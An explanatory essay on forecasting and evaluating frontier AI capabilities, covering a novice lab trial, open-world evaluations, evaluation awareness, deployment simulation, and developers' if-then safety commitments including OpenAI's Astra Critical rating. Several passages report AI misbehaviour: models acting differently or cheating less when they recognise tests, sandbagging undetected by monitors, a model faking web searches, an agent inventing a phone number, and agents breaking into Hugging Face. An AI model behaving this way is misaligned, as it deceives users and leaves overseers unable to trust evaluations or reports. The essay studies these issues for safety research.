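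Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the comparison is very imprecise. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

Results on the separate steps were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance overall, but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them.

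Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any benefit. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than a registered result. The trial is still reasonable evidence that these models did not make novices, say, five times as likely to succeed at such tasks. But it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it can't settle whether the models had that effect.

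Subject experts and people with good forecasting records had predicted that 12% of the trial's internet group and 27% of its AI group would complete the core sequence. They overestimated both groups and expected a large difference that did not appear.

The laboratory work differed from the written tests in several ways. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices did not always notice these errors. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show how to do the work by hand. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less.

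The trial leaves much uncertain about newer models. Its participants used the models of mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. A newer model that gives correct DNA sequences would remove one obstacle, and people are getting better at using AI. However, the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, so a novice working alone would have a harder time than these participants did. To measure how much laboratory success rises with each gain in written test scores, a forecaster would need similar trials on several generations of models. This trial alone took eight weeks to run, and its results took another six months to appear.

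### Long tasks in small numbers

A cheaper way to test AI outside benchmarks is to give one agent one long, real task and study everything it does. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call this an open-world evaluation in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. The agent usually works with real services and users, on a task that would take a person days or weeks. Humans may step in to remove obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested, and researchers judge the result mainly by reading the record of the agent's actions.

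Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate what AI systems can do. A task clear enough to grade automatically is also clear enough for developers to train on, so scores can rise faster than useful ability, even without faulty questions or leaked answers. But an agent that could do a task may fail it when it meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. A person can solve the puzzle for an agent on one task, but not for thousands of test runs.

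In their own experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple iPhone app for breathing exercises and get it published in Apple's App Store. Benchmarks already covered the programming, so they wanted to know whether an agent could handle the certificates, privacy policy, compliance forms and review process that come with publishing software.

The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. Humans intervened five times. Apple's rules or a software crash made four of these necessary, and the other came when the agent lost track of login details it already had. The experiment cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. The agent eventually changed its checking routine without being prompted, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

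The record also showed problems that a result of "published" or "not published" would have hidden. The agent made up a telephone number for Apple's form, although it had asked for help with the login details. The finished app has a sound switch that does nothing.

Such experiments can give early warning because they test the best an agent can do with a generous budget and some help. A task that an agent can do only under favourable conditions this year may soon be routine. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, so that the company could prepare for agents submitting apps in bulk.

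A single success is some evidence about an agent's success rate. If the true rate were below 5%, one attempt would have had less than a one-in-20 chance of working. But the result is compatible with any rate from 5% to 100%, and this reasoning fails if researchers try many tasks and publish only the ones that went well.

A few trials are a poor basis for comparing models. Suppose one agent succeeds at a task 30% of the time and another 60%, and each tries once. The better agent succeeds while the weaker one fails in only 42% of comparisons. They tie in 46%, and in the remaining 12% the weaker agent looks better. Repeating the experiment a year later doesn't give a clean trend either, because the internet will have changed and may include a description of the experiment.

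It can also be unclear what an open-world evaluation measures. When a group of Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, admirers said the agents had done months of expert work in days. Critics said a competent engineer would have written a better one. Both could be right, because finishing a large program and writing one good enough for others to rely on are different abilities. Kapoor and colleagues recommend stating before the run which ability is being tested and what a success would imply.

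### When a model recognises a test

Even a realistic test can mislead if the model recognises it as a test and acts differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it takes to be real and in 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 2.8%. If it mistakes 5% of real situations for tests, the rate in real use will be about 9.6%, more than three times the measured rate.

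OpenAI researchers measured GPT-5.2's awareness in three ways. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary tests with real ChatGPT conversations.

| Measure | Ordinary tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Model, asked directly, classifies the record as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model's reasoning states that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
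| Model reasons about how someone will grade or oversee it | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

When asked, GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every test, often from obvious signs such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution.py". Unprompted, it mentioned being tested in at most about a quarter of alignment test cases. Testers therefore can't remove every run affected by test recognition by discarding those in which a model mentions a test, since it may have recognised others without saying so. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports a similar concern from Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

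A later OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, which is the opposite of the usual worry that a model will behave better when it notices a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures. The test measured whether agents respect warnings they come across while working, and the real cases came from users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test. The models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

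The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the gap. Runs succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction will presumably try to ignore it.

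These percentages alone could reflect some other difference between the runs, but Hsu and Arnesen also tested experimentally what happens when models are given information about the test. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them its purpose changed success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. The study covers only six models, and the test situations only approximately match real ones. Still, it shows that a tester can't correct for awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always worse than test behaviour.

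A small experiment on Anthropic's models had a different result. In November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that offered an easy way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The line also gives a hint about what is being tested, so the result may still be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days.

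*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes what fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits can each reveal. According to Infobae's account, OpenAI said that every generation of its models has been better at detecting tests, and that an environment realistic enough for one generation may look artificial to the next. This makes forecasting difficult, because if a fixed test records less misbehaviour in each new model, the models may be improving or they may be getting better at recognising the test. The test has to become more realistic over time, but then its new scores can't be compared with the old ones.

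A model's awareness of being tested affects tests of capability less than tests of behaviour. If a model succeeds at a task, it has the ability whether or not it knew about the test, so Kapoor and colleagues told their agent about the evaluation. But a low score may reflect deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. In its report, Anthropic considers whether a model could sandbag on tests of dangerous capabilities, either on human instructions or by its own choice.

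### Predicting results before running the test

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes "prediction evaluations" to measure how well developers understand their own models. A developer sees the results of some tests on a model and must predict the results of other tests before anyone runs them.

For example, a regulator that must approve a new model could prepare a more varied set of tests like the developer's. It would describe the new tests to the developer in detail, without letting the developer run them, and ask for a prediction of whether the model will pass each one. It would then run the tests and compare the results with the predictions. If the predictions were little better than chance, the regulator could ask for more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release.

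The idea is that someone who can't predict a model's results on a second set of tests probably can't predict its behaviour among millions of users either. Successful predictions are weaker evidence than failed ones, because the second set may resemble the first much more than real use does. High accuracy also doesn't prove understanding. If a model passes 90% of the new tests, a developer who predicts a pass every time will be right 90% of the time. To detect this, Chan suggests comparing the developer's predictions with those of a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and training compute.

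Chan is unsure whether the exercise would be worth the effort. A developer with doubts about its tests could run more, and prediction may be so hard that everyone does equally badly. A regulator that punishes underestimates of danger would also encourage developers to overestimate it. Chan's remedy is to judge the reasoning behind the predictions as well as their accuracy.

### Replaying real conversations

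OpenAI has since tried something similar, with real use as the second test. Williams and colleagues call the method deployment simulation. A developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model and removes names and other identifying details. It cuts each conversation off after a user message and has the new, unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release, and the developer can check it later by grading real conversations in the same way.

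The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered three hypotheses and fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates. However, they had changed the method after GPT-5.4's release, so they did not make these predictions before the release.

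The simplest thing to predict is whether each kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Across the releases, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's standard test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These figures cover only forbidden content, because the standard test covers nothing else, and only cases where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, with the same threshold, the simulation was right 84% of the time. A test of difficult prompts can find serious failures, but on this evidence it is hardly better than chance at predicting whether they will become more or less common.

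The simulation did less well against a much simpler method, which is to assume that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. This assumption serves the same purpose as Chan's control group, since it requires no knowledge of the new model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the truth on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the registered test showed no overall advantage. The simulation was closer on eight of the 11 kinds whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but on only three of the nine whose rate changed less. The method is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, but a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change.

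Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones, but the prediction for calculator hacking was much further off. This is OpenAI's name for a behaviour that began with GPT-5.1, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

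To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations that real users had held with GPT-5.4 itself. Any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation, not from a change in what users asked. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect they generated the replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, and say they have since corrected this.

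Replay avoids much of the problem of evaluation awareness, because the conversations are real. On all three measures in the table above, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones. Agents are harder to simulate this closely, because their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation.

For agents, the researchers therefore had another model simulate the results of each action, as Anthropic did in some of its experiments. The simulator had access to the original record, a copy of the code and a database of past results. They worked with about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using Codex. A judge model was given pairs of real and simulated records and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these resources.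 This judge could not reliably tell the records apart, but OpenAI warned in its December statement that a model may still notice inconsistencies in simulated results and change its behaviour.

A regulator or academic without access to a company's records could use public conversations to make a rough forecast, at least for ordinary chat. With WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in about 64% of cases.

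### Why replay can't forecast new capabilities

Deployment simulation needs a finished model, since the developer has to run the model to get its replies. It can help a company decide whether to release a model it has already trained, but not predict how one it plans to train next year will behave.

Simulating conversations also works only for fairly common behaviour. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing at least one. After release, a service that handles 100 million conversations would produce about ten such failures. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, but a developer can do that only for risks it has some idea where to find.

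The simulation measures what a model tends to do in response to ordinary requests. Very few users ask it to break into a power company, so a low rate of harmful replies is weak evidence about whether the model could do it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) therefore presents the method as an addition to targeted tests and deliberate attempts to provoke failures.

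Old conversations may also be a poor guide to how people will use a more capable model. They contain no requests that depend on tools that earlier models lacked. They probably contain few requests that earlier models couldn't fulfil, because users learn what a model can do and stop asking for the rest. Once a new model can do those things, people will start asking for them, and the rates measured on old conversations may no longer apply.

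## Using predictions to decide when safeguards are needed

Safeguards may take months to build, so a developer that waits until it understands how a model behaves in real use may not have them in time. Several companies have therefore written down what they will do if a model reaches a certain level of capability, before they know which model will reach it or what a delay would cost them.

### If-then commitments

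Anthropic (2026) calls these promises conditional, or "if-then", commitments. It made its own in the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. For example, if a model could help someone make biological weapons, the company had to add stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above mostly undefined, because it did not yet know what such models would require.

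A commitment of this kind needs a capability threshold and tests that a model should pass far enough before reaching it to give the developer time to act. The developer must also commit to a response, such as better security or a pause in training.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High threshold makes existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat, so it also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

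In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company had specified what safeguards would be good enough.

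A test score does not trigger these responses by itself. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for deeper studies, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory trials. The group then makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

Under the framework, OpenAI is also supposed to begin work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. If it forecasts that a model will become Critical, it must treat that model with the same extreme caution as one that already is.

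### How much warning is enough

Suppose a developer can measure capability as a fraction of the dangerous level, and its best model is now at a quarter of that level. If capability doubles every four months, the developer's best model will reach the dangerous level after two doublings, or eight months. The next test is in six months, when the best model will be at about 71% of the dangerous level and two months away from reaching it. If the developer waits for that test before starting on safeguards that take five months to build, they will be three months late.

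If capability doubles every two months instead, the model crosses the dangerous level after four months. By the time of the test, its capability will be twice that level.

In general, a model at a fraction *f* of the threshold reaches it after

T × log₂(1/f)

months, where *T* is the doubling time. The developer's worst case is a model that narrowly avoids setting off the alarm at one test, because nobody will notice until the next. To have enough time even then, the developer must set the alarm at

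f = 2^(−(I + L)/T)

where *I* is the time between tests and *L* is the time needed to build safeguards. The table shows the result when safeguards take five months.

| Doubling time | Time between tests | Alarm level (share of threshold) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | 15% | 6.7-fold |
| 4 months | 1 month | 35% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 months | 6 months | 2.2% | 45-fold |
| 2 months | 1 month | 12.5% | 8-fold |

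Frequent testing helps most when progress is fast. But with a doubling time of two months, even a developer that tested continuously would need a margin of almost sixfold, because building the safeguards would still take five months. The developer could reduce that margin only by starting to build them before the alarm.

A very low alarm level may also be impossible to use, because a model at 2% of the dangerous level may score zero on every relevant test. The small models discussed earlier similarly showed no sign of an ability that appeared in larger models.

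The calculation is sensitive to the doubling time. A developer that tests every six months and needs five months to build safeguards would set the alarm at 39% of its threshold if it used AISI's first estimate for hacking tasks, a doubling time of eight months. If the true doubling time were 4.7 months, AISI's revised estimate, the developer would have only about two weeks to build the safeguards in the worst case.

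### The margins Anthropic set

The first version of Anthropic's policy required new tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation. It also required tests every three months, to catch gains from further training and better tools. The tests had to leave a sixfold buffer, so that they would flag a model well before anyone had trained a dangerous one with six times its effective compute.

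If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would grow about 1.8-fold between quarterly tests. If a model narrowly missed the alarm, 3.4-fold growth would be left before the danger level at the next test, or about six months. The fourfold rule guarded against a sudden jump, such as a much larger training run. If that rule triggered the next test, only 1.5-fold growth would be left, or about two months.

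Version 2, from October 2024, kept the fourfold rule but extended the other interval to six months' worth of accumulated improvements. At the same growth rate, this cut the worst-case warning time from about six months to a little over three. Anthropic (2026) explains that the shorter interval had led to rushed elicitation, which made the tests worse. Developers have to choose between frequent and thorough tests, since a hurried test can miss the ability it is meant to detect.

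Anthropic also reviewed how well it had kept to the first version. It found that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several attempts. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later. Under version 2, it would make informal forecasts of how far test results might improve before the next round of testing.

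So Anthropic had set a precise margin without a method for calculating it. The sixfold figure was still a reasonable precaution, just as a builder may add a safety factor without being able to calculate the exact load. But Anthropic couldn't use it to work out how many months it had.

### The "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic replaced this system in February 2026 with version 3 of the policy, partly because the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than the company expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but Anthropic could not establish whether they had passed it. It calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

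Its main example is biology. Anthropic's models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high. Suppose every dangerous model would pass a certain test, but so would 70% of harmless ones. If a developer thinks beforehand that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, a failure rules out the danger, while a pass raises the chance only to about 14%. Such tests therefore became much less informative once models began to pass them.

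Anthropic supported the laboratory trial of novices to get better evidence, but the result was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. If capability doubles every four months, then when results appear eight months after a trial begins, the models tested have a quarter of the capability of current ones.

When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it added the safeguards anyway, as it did for level 3 in May 2025. It considers the burden reasonable. This is a good policy when the burden is small compared with the possible harm. But Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and "we can't rule it out" turned out to be a weak argument for that.

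A similar problem arose with the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than the company liked. Anthropic had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

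Version 3.1, from April, defines that threshold more clearly as AI doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, compared with the pace of 2018 to 2024. METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had sped up 1.9-fold and that about 80% of the speed-up was due to AI, which implies a factor of about 1.7 from AI alone. But METR compared the recent pace with the period just before October 2025, when progress was probably faster than the 2018 to 2024 average. Against the older baseline, the factor could be above two. Even with a numerical threshold and an 11-week investigation, whether the threshold has been met depends on the choice of baseline.

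Two weeks after METR published its findings, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of reporting by the *Financial Times*, said that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

### What version 3 changed

Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter safeguards for very capable models are now recommendations for the industry. Anthropic argues that a single company may be unable to provide some of them. It cites a study by the research organisation RAND that found that security against the most capable states is not currently possible and will probably need help from national security agencies.

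Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing what its models can do, how they could cause harm and which safeguards are in place. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances.

Anthropic also dropped its earlier commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes the new policy's argument that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others without strong safeguards moved ahead. Version 3.1 of the policy adds that Anthropic can still pause if it thinks it should.

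Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that version 3 abandons the promise to slow down or stop when the company can't show that the risk is acceptable. This is a serious loss, because a company facing a costly delay has an incentive to decide that an ambiguous result is reassuring, and the earlier promise was meant to bind it before it knew how much a delay would cost. But Anthropic would have had to apply that promise using tests it no longer trusted to produce clear results. When it's unclear whether a binding rule applies, the rule can stop development for no reason or, more probably, encourage the company to interpret the evidence generously.

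### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical threshold

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and gave later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the same rating. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. The pause covered some of the training of Astra, which was not involved in the attack.

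On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Astra having reached the Critical level. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and evaluations run over the previous few days. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring the model's written reasoning whenever it acted as an agent, including during training and evaluation. Axios suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of that model's hacking abilities.

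Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presented the Hugging Face attack and the results for Astra as separate signs of growing risk. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its framework and that the new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%.

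OpenAI held back some larger reinforcement-learning runs for future versions of Astra until it had set stricter requirements for them. It restarted a large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later but limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built a replacement from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. V8 is the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the scores, which OpenAI measured without the released product's safeguards.

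| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100.0% | 78.5% |
| Replacement with flaws from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 11.5% |

Both models did far worse on the newer flaws. This could be because they had seen the older ones in training, or because the newer ones were harder to exploit. Either way, the new test made the models easier to compare. Astra had reached the maximum score on the old test, so the full size of its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could not be measured. On the new test, it succeeded more than three times as often. However, the new test has only 20 flaws, so each one counts for five percentage points.

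Neither test was designed to measure the ability to find unknown flaws, which defines a Critical model. Astra did find and use two such flaws during the replacement test. In separate assessments, experts tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found new flaws in both. In the browser, it combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer when someone opened a web page file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control.

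*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, the company that built test environments for Anthropic, reports that Astra's average success rate on simulated attack scenarios was 59%, up from 27%. On real software and hardware with no planted flaws, Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the easy, medium and hard levels, but it did not solve most of the medium and hard challenges. Neither model solved any challenges at the highest level.

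These results could support either rating, because the framework requires success against "many" hardened systems but gives no number, and OpenAI's announcement describes one browser and one operating system. Someone who wanted to avoid the Critical label could have argued that Astra had not yet shown enough. OpenAI applied the label even though it brought delays and extra cost.

### A prediction or a late detection?

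There is a good case for counting Astra as a success for prediction. OpenAI described the danger and defined a level for it in its first framework in December 2023, when no model was close to that level. The High rating in February gave about six months' notice that the next level was approaching, and OpenAI strengthened its protections against misuse with each later model. It acted on 7 August without waiting for proof. By the time it released the model 27 days later, it had limited access to the dangerous abilities and trained the model to refuse more requests for help with hacking.

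But in August OpenAI was testing a model that already existed. It had published no forecast that a model would become Critical in the summer of 2026, and it reached its conclusion after only a few days of evaluations. A Critical model is supposed to have special safeguards during development, yet OpenAI was still introducing some of them after the warning. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. Constantin's report shows that OpenAI was still revising the framework when Astra was close to or past that level.

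OpenAI had some protections in place by early August only because of the Hugging Face attack. Without the attack, its confinement would have been weaker when the first strong warning about Astra came.

Whether the warning came in time therefore depends on the risk. It came early enough to prevent misuse by the public, because OpenAI could hold the model back until the safeguards were ready. It came too late to prevent harm by the model itself during training or internal use, because OpenAI had already been running the model without those safeguards. There is no sign that Astra caused such harm, but the tests can't be credited with preventing it.

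The safeguards are also hard to judge. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its hacking rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, there would still be about a 59% chance that Astra complied with at least one. Filters and account checks would then have to stop the attacker.

Astra may make it harder to detect when a model reaches the next threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told the model to underperform in evaluations, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. The Preparedness Framework addresses deliberate underperformance with better elicitation or a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do. If monitors can't detect underperformance, the upper estimate has to be higher, and more models will fall into the zone of ambiguity.

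### Acting before the tests

By late 2026, both companies were taking some precautions whether or not a model had crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI also trains its most advanced models without live internet access, whatever the tests show about their ability to misuse it.

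Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next leading model by at least six weeks while it improved its security and alignment work. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

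A delay before training avoids the weakness of OpenAI's August warning because the safeguards come first. But the company may delay a model that would have turned out to be harmless, which a threshold is meant to prevent. Without a forecast, the company also has little basis for choosing six weeks over six months.

OpenAI has proposed a trigger that developers can measure before they know a model's abilities. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree not to train models below a certain loss until they have better ways to monitor and understand them. The paper gave approximate losses for several OpenAI models on the company's internal code, the kind of text OpenAI had used to forecast GPT-4. The losses were 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent model that solved open problems in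 mathematics. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

He does not claim to know which abilities those will be, and admits that it was not clear in advance which would appear at the earlier levels. His proposal therefore uses loss, which developers can predict much better than particular skills. They would stop at an agreed loss because something important might appear beyond it, even if nobody could name it or test for it.

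One difficulty with a limit of this kind is that nobody knows the irreducible loss, so equal reductions in loss may not mean equal progress. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 23% of the reducible loss if the irreducible loss were 0.50, but 55% if it were 0.65. Developers also use different training and test data, which makes their losses hard to compare.

Pre-training loss also does not reflect gains from post-training, including gains in reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports publishing this measure but notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Yet METR's 50% time horizon grew more than thirtyfold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A limit based only on loss would have missed most of that growth, so it could supplement capability tests but not replace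 them.

### A duty to forecast in the European Union

If OpenAI had published a forecast in February giving a range of dates for its first Critical model, outsiders could have checked the forecast in September. The European Union now asks for something close to this in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drew up the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Companies can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

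Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter must define risk tiers based mainly on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Measure 1.1 requires them to estimate when they reasonably expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

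A probability distribution can be useful even if it is wide. Suppose building safeguards early costs $20 million, and reaching the next tier without them would cause expected damage of $1 billion. Starting is then worthwhile once the chance of reaching the tier before the safeguards would be ready exceeds 2%. A company that can only estimate this chance as somewhere between 10% and 60% can still conclude that it should start.

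The duty has weaknesses. Each company defines its own tiers, so it can define the next tier too vaguely for anyone to check its estimate. A company may also give a late date to avoid stricter oversight, or an early one to impress investors. Under the code, companies send the details to regulators but need not publish more than a summary, so it is hard for outsiders to build a record of which forecasts came true.

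The code lets companies consider forecasts and surveys they produce together. Pooling could help because each company knows its own unreleased results and plans but must guess at the others'. If five companies' forecasts were each typically wrong by six months and their errors were independent, the average would typically be wrong by about 2.7 months. The average would still be wrong by six months if all five extended the same public trend, because they would share the same error. A pooled forecast should therefore record how each company reached its estimate as well as the predicted date.

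### Declaring and justifying assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers defend their assumptions before independent experts or stop development. Developers would then have to justify every part of an evaluation, not only their forecasts.

For an existing model, the developer would have to show that it had considered every serious way the model could cause harm, that its proxy tasks measured the abilities needed for those harms, and that its elicitation was good enough. For a future model, it would also have to show that the dangerous ability could not appear without its precursor and that its tests would find the precursor early enough.

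In the spring of 2026, the rule would have required OpenAI to state how it expected to notice a model between High and Critical, and to show that it tested often enough to notice one before the model was in wide internal use. The events of August suggest that the company would have had trouble showing that it tested often enough. An expert who asked about this in April might have persuaded OpenAI to introduce the stricter controls earlier.

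Anthropic has adopted part of the idea. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) is organised as a series of numbered claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the company has considered the threats sufficiently. One limitation Anthropic lists is that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low.

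Barnett and Thiergart would stop development when the justification is inadequate but, as that verdict shows, reviewers can reject an argument and still accept its conclusion for other reasons. A regulator would need a standard for how much justification is enough, and the people best able to judge may work for the developers or depend on them for access.

A broader objection is that the rule might stop all advanced AI development immediately. Barnett and Thiergart themselves think developers can't currently justify many of the assumptions well. If so, a government that adopted the rule would be imposing a moratorium, and critics could fairly ask it to debate the moratorium openly. Barnett and Thiergart could answer that a safety test shouldn't be used to justify continuing development if nobody can defend its assumptions.

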